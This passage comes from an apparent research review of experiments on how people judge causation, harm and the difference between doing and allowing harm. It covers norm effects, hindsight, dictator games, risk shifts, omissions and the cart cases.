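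| Story and timing of the question | Relevant rule | Unrelated rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash bags, before the outcome | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Trash bags, after | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Shooting range, before the outcome | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Shooting range, after | 1.08 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

People who knew the ending thought Mark should have seen the accident coming when he had the wrong bags or a packet of potato chips. People who hadn't yet read the ending saw no such difference, and none of their four figures for unrelated and silly rules is statistically significant. But after reading the ending, these same people also rated Mark as more of a cause when he had broken one of those rules, with effects between 0.57 and 0.81. So an estimate of the risk made without hindsight can't explain why the rules mattered.

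It is reasonable to think that breaking a relevant rule, such as by leaving bags in a forbidden place or shooting at a closed range, creates a more foreseeable danger. But at the shooting range, the effect on causal ratings (1.67) was over three times as large as the effect on foreseeability before the outcome (0.50), so foreseeability leaves much of the effect on causal ratings unexplained.

The hindsight result matters in court, where jurors must judge what a defendant could have foreseen at the time, even though they already know what happened.

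### Is it the wish to blame?

Güver and Kneer think the blame explanation fits these results best. On this explanation, readers disapprove of Mark for ignoring the rules, want to blame him, and so overestimate how much he caused. The researchers' evidence is that the rules' effect on causal ratings in the first and third experiments nearly vanished when they controlled for blame ratings. For the relevant rules, the estimated effect fell from 2.35 points to 0.32.

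This evidence is weaker than it looks. The results would be the same if people first decided who had caused the injuries and then blamed him accordingly. They would also be the same if "caused the injuries" and "is to blame for the injuries" meant nearly the same thing to participants, which is roughly the idea behind the accountability and responsibility explanations. Güver and Kneer accept that the accountability explanation fits most of their results.

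The counterfactual explanation seems to fare worse, because obeying a silly rule would not have prevented the harm. But most of these rules can be obeyed in two ways. The shooting range forbids anyone to shoot without gloves and glasses, so Mark could have complied by putting them on, which would not have prevented the hiker's injury, or by not shooting, which would have. A man whose bags are the wrong colour could buy blue ones or keep the grey ones indoors. If some readers imagined the second kind of obedience, the counterfactual explanation would predict the higher rating. Güver and Kneer did not ask participants what they imagined, so they call their evidence against this explanation preliminary. They do think the side-by-side answers make this explanation unlikely, since most people treated the two men alike.

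The rules may also have carried more information than Güver and Kneer intended. A man who shoots without protective glasses looks careless about safety, and asking whether the accident was foreseeable doesn't fully capture that impression. A man who agrees to wear a cap and then spoils a world record for everyone has done something more annoying than break a silly rule. The sailor's knot rule is least open to this objection, because it is hard to see what anyone could learn about fire safety from how a man ties his rubbish, and it still had an effect of 0.89 in the third experiment.

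### What a comparison can show

Güver and Kneer's argument that people are making a mistake rests mainly on the side-by-side design. When people can see that the cap is the only difference between two stories, most say it shouldn't matter. So by their own standards, the people who read only one story and let the cap affect their judgment were wrong.

The method has worked elsewhere. Philosophers call it "moral luck" when two people act equally carelessly but only one of them happens to cause harm. People who see only one of the cases blame the unlucky person much more. According to Güver and Kneer, Kneer and Machery (2019) found that this difference in blame, and a similar one in judgments of negligence, largely disappeared when people saw both cases together. Kneer and Machery concluded that the outcome had biased the judgments of single cases, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

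One objection is that participants who see two nearly identical stories on one page may think their consistency is being tested and give matching ratings to avoid seeming foolish. Güver and Kneer also always put the story without a rule first, so participants could choose a rating for Mark and repeat it for John.

A comparison also gives people new information. Someone who reads only that Mark came to the festival in his underwear may reasonably assume that the story mentions it because it had something to do with the accident. Someone who also reads the other version sees the same accident happen without it. Her new answer may be better because she knows more, not because she has overcome a wish to blame. On this account, the first reader was still mistaken about the underwear, but she made the mistake because she misread the story.

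Showing people more does not always shrink the effect of a violation, either. Sytsma (2019), in *The Effects of Single versus Joint Evaluations on Causal Attributions*, compared asking participants to rate one person in a story with asking them to rate both. Icard and colleagues had asked about one person when they found deflation, the lower rating for a rule-breaker in either-suffices cases. Sytsma asked about both and could not reproduce their results in four studies. He then found that participants generally gave higher ratings when they rated both people, and that the increase was larger for a person who had broken a rule. It would be arbitrary to call one of these formats reflective and the other biased.

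(Sytsma's result also weakens deflation as evidence against the blame explanation, at least in stories about people. Adults in Ozdemir and Walker's experiments showed the same pattern when choosing between two spinning stars, so the pattern itself probably isn't an artefact of asking about one candidate.)

These objections matter more for the claim about blame than for the claim that people are mistaken. The colour of a trash bag is not a good reason to call someone a cause of a fire under any of the four explanations, and most participants agreed once they saw the two cases together. It is much less certain that a wish to blame produced the mistake. A researcher could learn more by telling single-story readers the missing information directly, for example that the fire would have spread the same way from a blue bag. If the effect remained, misreading the story could not explain it.

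### The rules that did matter

Most experiments on the norm effect use relevant rules, and for these the side-by-side test suggests that the effect is not a mistake. About two-thirds of participants in the festival comparison, and nearly 60% in the trash comparison, could see that the relevant rule was the only difference but thought it mattered, and still gave a different causal rating to the man who had broken it.

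Güver and Kneer acknowledge that this is a problem for the blame explanation. They tentatively suggest that some biases persist even when people can see the inconsistency. Kahneman and Tversky found that people choose differently between the same medical programmes depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost, and many still find both answers appealing after seeing the inconsistency. The norm effect could persist in the same way. But then the comparison no longer tests for bias in the way that the argument about silly rules needs, because the effect would count as a bias whether it vanished or survived, and no result could be evidence that people are judging correctly.

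The accountability explanation also fits poorly here. Participants answered one causal question about both men, with one rating scale directly below the other, so it would be strange for them to read "caused" in one sense for Mark and in another for John.

The responsibility and counterfactual explanations both predict that the effect will persist. Smoking where it is forbidden plausibly makes a man more responsible for a fire than smoking where the rules don't mention it. It is also easier to imagine him not smoking where it is forbidden. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct, or whether both are.

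Disapproval probably accounts for part of the gap too. In the single-story experiments, the silly rules had between about a third and three-fifths of the effect of the relevant ones. This only roughly indicates how much of the ordinary norm effect comes from disliking the rule-breaker, since people may disapprove more strongly of someone who ignores a smoking ban than of someone who takes off a cap. Still, it suggests that earlier studies mixed a defensible effect with an indefensible one, since nearly all of them used relevant rules and many showed each person only one story.

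Whether the defensible part of the effect is correct depends on why the question was asked. If a judge wants to know whether the fire would have happened without the cigarette, the answer should be the same whether or not the festival allowed smoking. But a judge deciding which of two necessary acts to hold against someone has good reason to ask about the ban. The way people use the word "cause" also doesn't settle what causation is. McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* examines the main reasons for moving from norm-sensitive judgments to a normative theory of causation itself, and argues that in each case the evidence better supports a theory without norms.

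## Do people count someone as harmed only if the act left them worse off?

There are far fewer experiments on harm than on causation. Most of the relevant studies measure related judgments, such as whether an act was wrong, whether a risk is acceptable or how much a victim should receive. The evidence is therefore thinner than it is for broken rules and causes, and some of it comes from a single pair of experiments.

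On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If people judge harm this way, changing what would have happened otherwise should change their answers, even if what actually happens to her stays the same. On its main rival, the non-comparative account, an act harms someone if and only if it causes her to be in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain. On a third account, harm depends on how she is now compared with how she was before the act. If people judge harm in either of these two ways, changing the alternative shouldn't change their answers.

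### Sharing a dollar

Two philosophers tested this question with real money in a pair of experiments that began in the winter of 2017. The first used the dictator game, a standard experiment in economics. One player receives a dollar and decides how much to give, in ten-cent steps, to a second player who has no say. Both also earn 50 cents for taking part. The researchers recruited 354 Americans on Mechanical Turk and assigned half of them to be givers.

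In the second experiment, each of 176 givers had eleven possible recipients. The researchers had matched each recipient in advance to a different amount, from zero to a dollar in ten-cent steps, and a recipient could receive only that amount. If the giver kept everything, the recipient matched to zero learned of the choice and answered questions about it, while the other ten never heard about the game. A more generous choice would have paid a different person, so the recipient matched to zero would have received nothing whatever the giver chose.

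| | Ordinary game | Different-recipient game |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift | $0.238 | $0.155 |
| Givers who kept the whole dollar | 56 of 177 | 81 of 176 |
| Givers who split it equally | 38 of 177 | 21 of 176 |
| Players who said that giving nothing harms the recipient | 45% | 19% |
| Givers who said their own choice did harm | 19% | 8% |
| Recipients who said the choice harmed them | 31% | 16% |
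| Givers who called their gift fair | 71% | 68% |
| Recipients who called the gift fair | 42% | 57% |

In both games, a recipient who gets no bonus still has her 50 cents, so she isn't in a bad state and is no worse off than before. The important difference between the games is whether she could have had more. Neither the non-comparative account nor the before-and-after account predicts that this will matter, yet the share of players who saw harm in giving nothing fell by more than half.

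Givers answered after they had chosen, so some may have been making excuses for themselves. But recipients had nothing to excuse, and the share of them who thought that giving nothing does harm also fell, from 48% to 23%. Givers also called their gifts fair about as often in both games, so a general change in how they felt about their own conduct doesn't easily explain why they saw less harm.

Opinion was still split. In the ordinary game, 55% of players said that giving nothing does no harm, although the recipient would have been better off with a gift. The researchers concluded that these players were probably using a different notion of harm.

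That may be too quick, because someone can accept the comparative account and still deny that a stingy giver does harm. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) discusses a case the philosopher Ben Bradley raised against the account. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. The account seems to imply that Batman harms Robin, but Bradley thinks Batman merely fails to benefit him. Hanna replies that the answer depends on what Batman would have done if he hadn't changed his mind. If he would have handed over the clubs, keeping them harms Robin, but only a little. Anyone who finds even this implausible can amend the account so that only losses above a certain size count as harm. A player who thinks this way could say that missing out on part of a dollar is too small a loss to count. Another might assume that a giver who kept everything would otherwise have given only ten cents.

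None of the three accounts predicts the answer of the 19% who saw harm in the second game. Some may have been thinking of the other ten people, several of whom did miss out on money. People may also lack a single test for harm and respond to different features in different cases.

The design has other limits. Nobody lost more than the chance of a dollar, so the games show little about injury or death. They can't distinguish the non-comparative account from the before-and-after account, because both predict no harm in either game. The games also differ in ways other than the recipient's alternative. A giver who faces eleven strangers may care less about any one of them, an effect psychologists call compassion fade. Although people gave about a third less when they saw less harm, the experiments don't show that one led to the other.

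### When the alternative is a different person

The second game imitates the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984. Suppose a government uses up natural resources instead of conserving them, and life two centuries later is much worse as a result. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive then would never have been born if the government had conserved resources. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not left any of them worse off, and the comparative account implies that it hasn't harmed them.

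In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) explained the problem to 763 people and then asked them about such cases. In one case, most respondents said that a choice leading to worse lives for future people would be both harmful and wrong, even though it left no particular person worse off. Respondents were divided on another case.

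The survey also asked about the Zika virus, which can damage a foetus if a woman catches it while pregnant. Killing mosquitoes protects children who would be born anyway, whereas contraception lets women delay pregnancy until the danger has passed, so different children are born. Most respondents preferred to fund mosquito control, but 66% of those who preferred it said the identity of the children did not influence their choice.

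This sample is far from typical. Respondents came through an advertisement on the website of *Aeon*, a magazine of ideas, and half had a graduate degree. Another 550 people started the survey but didn't finish. Doolabh and colleagues also acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood the problem. If respondents did understand it, many don't think of harm as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

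The survey and the money games may be compatible. A person living in a ruined environment may be badly off, unlike a person who misses a bonus. Perhaps people see harm whenever someone either ends up badly off or could easily have been better off. Neither study tested this, and a good test would vary both factors within the same story.

### The chance of harm

An act can also make someone worse off by putting her at greater risk. If people measure that kind of harm by comparison, they should care about how much the act raises the risk, not how high the risk was to begin with.

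*Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies on this question. In the first, 1,019 people each read one story about a man called Harry. In half of the stories, Harry can save two people for certain, but his plan raises the risk of death for a group of four bystanders by 25 percentage points, which amounts to one expected death (0.25 × 4). In the other half, Harry can kill one bystander to lower the risk of death for a group of eight by 25 points, which again saves two expected lives for one lost. The 25-point change therefore applies to the harm in the first version and to the benefit in the second. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

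| Range in which the risk changes | Raising the risk to four bystanders | Lowering the risk to eight people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| 25% to 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 75% to 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

People became much less willing to raise the risk as it approached certainty, even though the expected number of deaths was always the same. When Harry lowered a risk, the range made no statistically significant difference.

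The largest drop comes at the last step, so people may simply object to making a death certain. Ryazanov and colleagues report that the trend holds without that step, but they give identical statistics for both analyses, which can't be right if they left out a quarter of the participants. A later study that avoided certainty gives better evidence. People still preferred raising a risk from 5% to 50% (0.71) to raising it from 50% to 95% (−0.56).

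Ryazanov and colleagues came closest to directly testing how people judge harm. They asked 222 people how harmful Harry's plan was for the four bystanders. People rated the plan as considerably more harmful when it raised the bystanders' risk from 75% to 100% than when it raised it from 0% to 25%. The risk rises by the same amount in both cases, so a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened doesn't explain the difference. Some participants may have been rating how badly off the bystanders were once the plan was under way, which is closer to the non-comparative account.

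The final level of risk could matter more than the size of the increase. In a study with 329 people, approval averaged 1.27 when the risk ended at 50% and −1.18 when it ended at 100%. Whether Harry had added 25 or 50 percentage points made no significant difference. The result was much the same among the 71% who could recall both figures, so overlooking the starting risk doesn't fully explain it.

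Ryazanov and colleagues then looked for the point at which people would accept a larger increase in risk to avoid a higher final risk. Some participants judged a plan that raised the risk from 0% to X%, and others judged a plan that raised it from X% to 100%. If people considered only expected deaths, they would rate the two plans equally when X is 50. When people saw only one plan, the ratings were equal when X was 75. When X was 95, they clearly preferred the increase from 95% to 100%.

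The same people then saw both plans together, each affecting a different group of four. They now preferred raising one group's risk of death from 0% to 85%, which adds 3.4 expected deaths, to raising the other's from 85% to 100%, which adds 0.6. Even when 95% replaced 85%, making the expected deaths 3.8 and 0.2, they had no clear preference. So comparing the plans side by side moved people further from minimizing expected deaths. In Güver and Kneer's experiments, a comparison led most people to stop letting a silly rule influence them, but here it strengthened a preference that looks just as odd arithmetically. Ryazanov and colleagues treat the side-by-side answers as people's considered views. In the 85% case, the plan people preferred is expected to kill nearly six times as many as the other. A defender of that preference could say that a group with a 15% chance of survival has a special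 claim not to lose it, but the other group has a claim to its safety as well.

Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the range matters for harms but not for benefits because people believe in a right not to be harmed but no matching right to be helped, and that the right becomes stronger as death becomes more certain. The result also fits other researchers' finding that people draw finer distinctions among bad acts than among good ones. Neither explanation was tested directly. The two sets of stories also differ in that Harry kills someone for certain whenever he lowers a risk, which may have occupied readers' attention. The effect does seem specific to harming people, since the range didn't matter when Harry was risking his own $10,000 investment.

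### Do victims deserve more when a better outcome is easy to imagine?

On the comparative account, the size of a harm depends on how much better the alternative would have been, not on how easily that alternative comes to mind. In 1986, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in their norm theory that how easily people think of an alternative does affect how they react. They argued that abnormal events bring a normal alternative to mind, which makes a bad outcome feel worse.

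Miller and Cathy McFarland tested the idea that year with a story about a man who walks in on a shop robbery, is shot, and loses the use of his right arm. The injury is the same in every version, but the man is either in his regular shop or in one he rarely visits. Participants awarded him more compensation when he was in the shop he rarely visits. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 stood for a million dollars, the average award was 5.37 for that shop and 4.52 for his regular one (d = 0.36).

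Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated the experiment twice with 342 people each time and did not find the effect (d = 0.09 and 0.05). They had to reconstruct the story because the original article didn't print it. In the second attempt, they followed suggestions from the original researchers and also removed a note that a typical award was $500,000, since many answers in the first had clustered around that figure, but these changes made no difference. A small effect is still possible, but the originally reported effect now looks too large.

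The effect on regret held up much better. In one of Kahneman and Miller's stories, two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker and are robbed, but only one of them regularly gives lifts. In the original study, 88% expected the driver who didn't regularly give lifts to feel more regret, and in the replication 92% did. People also thought the man in the robbery story would feel more regret in the unusual shop (d = 0.50 and 0.56), even though they awarded him no more money. Kutscher and Feldman suggest that people deciding on compensation try to be objective, as a judge or juror would.

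Other studies do find an effect on compensation. In *A Tale of 2 Curries*, people awarded more to an accident victim when exceptional circumstances had led up to the accident, and judged those who caused it to be more negligent. Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, combined the available experiments and found an average effect on compensation of 0.39, on a scale much like that of d. Such an average can be too high if researchers publish successful experiments more often than failed ones. Two failed preregistered replications, each about twice the size of the original study, are a good reason to doubt that the effect on compensation is this large. There is firmer evidence that people expect a victim to feel worse when things could easily have gone differently, but they may expect this without thinking the harm was greater.

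### Does "harm" already mean something unjust?

Hanna suspects, though he has no data, that we often "moralize" harm, meaning that we are more likely to call an act harmful if we think it was wrong or badly motivated. This could explain why the Joker seems to harm Robin and Batman doesn't, although both deprive Robin of the same golf clubs. If Hanna is right, people's judgments about harm depend on more than anyone's welfare. He considers this tendency a mistake, because earthquakes and justified self-defence harm people without wronging anyone.

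Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, give evidence on the closely related question of when people judge a harmful act to be wrong. Many acts cause suffering without seeming wrong, such as ending a relationship or punching an opponent in a boxing match. Kürthy and Sousa argue that people condemn a harmful act when they think the person caused the suffering unjustly.

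They tested this on 888 people with four pairs of stories. In one pair, an employer decides not to renew two workers' contracts, knowing that this will distress them. In the first version, the workers are his least experienced, and he needs the savings to become profitable. In the second, they have worked exceptionally hard, and the company is already so successful that he gains only a little. In another pair, a boxer hurts his opponent with either a legal punch or an illegal one. In every pair, people more often called the act morally wrong in the unjust version, though the effect was modest for the contracts and very large for the boxers. Within every story, people's answers about injustice and wrongness were also strongly correlated (.82 to .89).

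This is good evidence that people judge causing suffering to be wrong when they see it as unjust. Nearly all participants agreed that the distress or injury was foreseeable, including those who saw nothing unjust about it. The results aren't evidence that the word "harm" implies injustice, because Kürthy and Sousa use it to mean pain or suffering and never asked participants whether the word applied.

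The money games suggest that people at least partly separate unfairness from harm. In the ordinary game, 42% of recipients called their gift fair and 31% said it had harmed them, so a good number must have thought it unfair but harmless. A direct test would vary only how just an act was, keep the injury and what would have happened without the act the same, and ask people whether the act harmed anyone.

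### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have meanwhile written exact definitions of harm. If U is a person's actual welfare and U* is her welfare under the default action, Richens and colleagues split the effect of an action into two parts:

harm = average of max(0, U* − U)

benefit = average of max(0, U − U*)

The benefit minus the harm equals the change in expected welfare. In one example, two treatments have equal survival rates. Of every 100 patients, the first treatment saves 30 who would have died and kills none who would have lived, while the second saves 40 and kills 10. Both save a net 30 lives, but an evaluator that gives extra weight to harm will choose the first. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* applies the same idea to an AI system's expectations, and shows that an observer can infer approximately how much harm the system expects from a decision based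 on its behaviour.

This measure agrees with only some of the answers people give. It assigns Harry's plan one expected death whether the risk rises from 0% to 25% or from 75% to 100%, provided the plan rescues none of the bystanders who would have died anyway. People saw the increase from 75% to 100% as more harmful. In the ordinary money game, the measure counts 50 cents' worth of harm when a giver keeps everything if the default is an equal split, but none if the default is keeping the money. In the second game, it counts no harm to the recipient matched to zero under either default. The measure can therefore reproduce the drop between the games only if the default is to give something.

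Beckers and colleagues propose, roughly, that an act harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default level of welfare and a different act would have led to a better outcome. Their definition of causation is more permissive than the but-for test, so an act can count as harmful even when a backup cause would have done the same damage. Whether an act counts as harmful also depends on the default they choose. Keeping the whole dollar harms nobody if the default is the 50 cents that every player receives, but it does harm if the default includes a fair share of the dollar.

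Neither definition is based on data about what people call harmful. Richens and colleagues stipulate the survival rates in the two-treatment case and judge for themselves that only the second treatment harms patients. Beckers and colleagues test their definition mainly on examples from the philosophical literature, where philosophers' intuitions are treated as the correct answers. Many readers will agree about the two treatments. Failures to benefit are less reliable test cases because intuitions about them differ. Bradley finds it implausible that Batman harms Robin, but 45% of the players in the ordinary game thought that someone who keeps the whole dollar does harm.

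## How do people judge harm that was allowed or not prevented?

Countless failures to act are but-for causes of any harm. Suppose Sam goes away for the weekend and asks her friend Mary to water her plant. Mary agrees but doesn't do it, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if either Mary or George Bush had watered it. Sam will blame Mary and not Bush, though both failures pass the but-for test. The counterfactual comparative account has the same problem if failing to act counts as an act, because Mary and Bush each left Sam worse off than she would otherwise have been.

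Saying that failures to act are never causes would avoid this problem, but it would also imply that parents who never feed their baby don't cause its death, which few people would accept. A process theorist can easily take this view, because nothing passes from Mary to the plant.

Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard's *Cause by Omission and Norm* (2016) starts from the plant story and defends another answer, proposed by the philosopher Sarah McGrath in 2005. On McGrath's account, an omission (a failure to act) causes an outcome only if the missing act would normally have prevented it. "Normally" covers what people are supposed to do as well as what usually happens. Mary had promised to water the plant, so her omission is a cause and Bush's isn't.

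In one experiment, 58 people read about Bash Ball, an invented game in which players try to reach the other team's zone without getting hit. Zach doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where an opponent is, and the opponent knocks Harmon out of the game. When the rules let Zach talk to Harmon, 72% of readers agreed that his silence caused Harmon to get out, compared with 24% when the rules forbade it.

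This story tests McGrath's idea only if readers expect players to help their own team, because being allowed to speak isn't the same as having a duty to speak. The second experiment involves a clearer duty. A machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate oils it. Oiling it was Janet's job, and Kate was either her backup or had no responsibility for it. Among 65 people, 92% said that Kate's omission caused the breakdown when she was the backup, but only 21% did when she wasn't.

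Nearly everyone also named Janet as a cause, whether Kate was at fault (95%) or not (96%). The breakdown needed both omissions, so supersession should have made Janet seem less of a cause when Kate was at fault too. This may have happened without changing the percentages, since people can agree less strongly and still answer "yes".

For McGrath's account to hold, people must deny that a blameless omission is a cause. The norm effect, in which they rate it lower than a blameworthy one, is not enough. Most participants denied that it was a cause, but between a fifth and a quarter did not.

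Participants may also have taken "caused" to mean "was to blame for". To avoid relying on how people interpret a survey question, Henne and colleagues gave another 136 people a memory test. The story now said that Kate's omission "allowed" the machine to break down, and participants later had to recall the verb. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered some form of "cause", compared with 48% when she wasn't. This makes it less likely that people were just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. It doesn't show which meaning of "cause" people had in mind, because the word could come to mind more easily in either sense when Kate has neglected a duty.

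In *Absence and Abnormality*, Vaassen (2022) argues that norm-based accounts of omissions fail in cases of double prevention, like the clip in which one ball clears the way for another. This is an objection to using norms to define causation, and it doesn't challenge the finding about what people say.

### Why do actions seem more causal?

Even when nobody has a duty, people judge actions to be more causal than equivalent inactions, which psychologists call the action effect. Suppose a company sends free coffee to everyone on its mailing list. It seems reasonable to say that a new subscriber got the coffee because she signed up, but less reasonable to say that someone already on the list got it because she did not unsubscribe. Cushman and Young (2011) concluded that the action effect is also the main reason people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions.

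An obvious explanation is that a click physically sets off a chain of events, while leaving things alone doesn't. Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019), in *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, compared this with an explanation based on imagination. On the second explanation, people find it easier to imagine someone not doing what she did than doing something she didn't do, so they notice more readily that the coffee depended on the click.

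The two explanations make different predictions for either-suffices cases. In the necessity-sufficiency model, an event's score in these cases is how readily people imagine it happening. People imagine leaving something alone more easily than changing it, so inactions should get higher ratings than actions. If the physical explanation is right, inactions should still get lower ratings, because they never transfer force.

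In one story, Ned's motorboat starts only if the motor is in the lock position. Ned either moves it into that position or finds it there and leaves it alone, and the boat starts when he turns the key. In the either-suffices version, the boat starts if the motor is in the lock position or the gear is in neutral, and the gear is already in neutral. Each participant read one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the boat started because Ned changed, or did not change, the motor's position. A final experiment used new stories to compare the two structures directly.

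| Experiment | Structure | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (806 people) | One condition needed | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Second (806 people) | Either-suffices | 2.72 | 4.11 |
| Third (1,695 people) | Both-needed | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| Third (same group) | Either-suffices | 3.26 | 4.50 |

The action effect reversed, as the imagination-based explanation predicts. A theory based only on force can't explain this reversal. The reversal was also larger than the original effect, as the necessity-sufficiency model tends to predict. But ratings of actions in the both-needed stories were close to the top of the scale, which may have made the original effect look smaller than it was.

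The motorboat story may be flawed because some of the low ratings for Ned's action could come from its timing. The gear is already in neutral when he moves the motor, so his action comes last and changes nothing. When either of two events would have been enough to cause an outcome, people tend to favour the earlier one as the cause.

There is also little direct evidence that imagining alternatives produces the effect. Henne and colleagues asked people how relevant it was to consider the alternative to what Ned did. Their answers did not differ between actions and inactions, although the causal ratings again showed both patterns. People may imagine alternatives without being able to report it, but then the only evidence for the explanation is the pattern of ratings. The stories also involve no harm. The researchers expected moral judgments of actions and omissions to reverse too in either-suffices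 cases, but they did not test this.

### Carts and rocks

Ethicists often distinguish between doing harm and allowing it, and much depends on the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* points out that if doing harm is no worse than allowing it, nobody should object to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible. By the same reasoning, there should be an outcry at our failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and measles.

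Some conduct doesn't fit easily on either side. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, adapted four cases from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. In each, a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom:

- John pushes the cart.
- The cart is already rolling, and John could put a rock in its way but doesn't.
- The cart is already rolling, and John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of its path.
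- The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John takes the rock away.

Philosophers agree that John does harm in the first case and allows it in the second, but they disagree about the other two. Philippa Foot holds that John only allows harm when he takes the rock away, because he lets an existing threat continue. Bennett's account emphasises how a person moves, so it implies that John does harm in both disputed cases. Barry and colleagues propose a third category, enabling harm, for cases where a person's action matters to the harm but no complete causal process runs from the action to the injury.

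Each case had two versions. In the culpable version, John knows that Tom will get hurt and could easily avoid it. In the innocent version, he doesn't know and nobody could expect him to. Three separate groups of 240 people took part, with 30 people reading each version. The first group chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", the second could also choose "enabling harm", and the third rated from 1 to 7 whether John should compensate Tom.

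| What John does | Version | First group: "allowing" | Second group: "enabling" | Third group: compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Culpable | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| | Innocent | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Doesn't stop the cart | Culpable | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| | Innocent | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Culpable | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| | Innocent | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Takes the rock away | Culpable | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
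| | Innocent | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |

When people had only two labels to choose from, they placed the disputed cases between the clear ones. When "enabling" was also an option, it was the most common answer for both disputed cases. In the case where John knowingly took the rock away, though, only one more person chose "enabling" than "doing".

John's culpability also changed the descriptions. When he innocently took the rock away, 80% chose "allowing" rather than "doing", which is odds of 4 to 1. When he did it knowingly, 37% chose "allowing", or odds of about 0.58 to 1. The odds of "allowing" were therefore about 6.9 times as high when he was innocent (an odds ratio of 6.9). Across all four cases, the odds ratio was 3.49. The difference was not statistically significant for blocking Tom's escape or for not stopping the cart, but groups of 30 are too small to rule out an effect in either case.

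The compensation ratings are the best evidence that enabling harm is a separate category, because people treat it like doing harm when the person is at fault and like allowing harm when he isn't. Participants thought a culpable John owed about as much for blocking Tom or taking the rock away as for pushing the cart, and clearly less for just failing to stop it. They thought an innocent John owed about as little for blocking Tom or taking the rock away as for failing to stop the cart, and clearly more for pushing it.

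But people don't follow the proposed definition closely when they choose labels. When John innocently pushed the cart, 53% said he enabled the harm, although an unbroken causal process runs from his push to Tom's injury. Some participants probably chose "enabling" because it sounds less accusatory than "doing". People also use the word for omissions, which the definition excludes. In *Norms and the meaning of omissive enabling conditions*, Henne, Bello and colleagues give the example that not flunking out of college enabled you to graduate but didn't cause you to.

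### Is it morality or foresight?

The culpable and innocent versions differ in what John knows, so people may have been responding to whether he could foresee the injury rather than to whether he behaved badly. Barry and colleagues acknowledge this objection, citing *Judgments of cause and blame* (Lagnado and Channon, 2008), which examines how intention and foreseeability affect what people call a cause. Someone who pushes a cart at a man he can see has a plan that includes the injury, and the cart experiments can't rule out that people use "doing harm" to describe carrying out such a plan, without condemning it.

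*Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports an experiment that largely avoids the problem. In the story, as described in *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (Knobe, 2010), Dr Bennett disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator, knowing that the man will die and wanting him to. In one version, the doctor thinks the man deserves to die with dignity. In the other, he thinks "this bum" is wasting his time and resources. Readers of the first version tended to say that the doctor allowed the man's life to end, while readers of the second tended to say that the doctor ended it.

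The doctor foresees and intends the same death in both versions, so foresight can't explain the difference. Among people who read the first version, those who thought euthanasia was generally wrong were less inclined to say that the doctor allowed the death. They all read the same words, so their moral views are the most likely source of the disagreement, though a correlation can't prove it.

Rodríguez-Arias, Rodríguez López and colleagues found a similar pattern in *How do people use 'killing', 'letting die' and related bioethical concepts?* (2020), a study of 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople. Participants read about a doctor who withheld life support, withdrew it or gave a lethal injection, and a patient who either consented or objected. They then chose whether the doctor "ended the patient's life" or "allowed the patient's life to end", and whether the doctor or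 the illness caused the death (described in the researchers' summary, *What counts as killing and what as letting die?*).

When the patient wanted to die, people treated the illness as the cause and said the doctor allowed the death, but when the patient objected, they treated the doctor as the cause and said he ended the patient's life. Consent affected these judgments even for the injection, which is plainly an action, and for withholding treatment, which is plainly an omission. Medical training evidently doesn't give people a morally neutral way to use these words. But consent changes more than whether the doctor acts wrongly, because a patient who asks to die shares responsibility for the decision.

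Saying that someone "did harm" is therefore partly a moral judgment. The argument "he did harm, so he acted wrongly" is less informative than it looks, since the speaker may have chosen "did" because she already disapproved. The labels "did harm" and "allowed harm" in an AI evaluator's training data would also partly reflect moral judgments.

But people's moral verdict only partly explains whether they say John "did" or "allowed" harm. When he did nothing, most people said he "allowed" harm even if he was culpable, and when he pushed the cart, 57% of the first group said he "did" harm even though he was innocent. Similarly, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments* that a person's intentions affected whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they classified it as a killing.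 If people simply called an act a killing whenever they condemned it, intentions should have affected both judgments.

### Would people pay to punish an omission?

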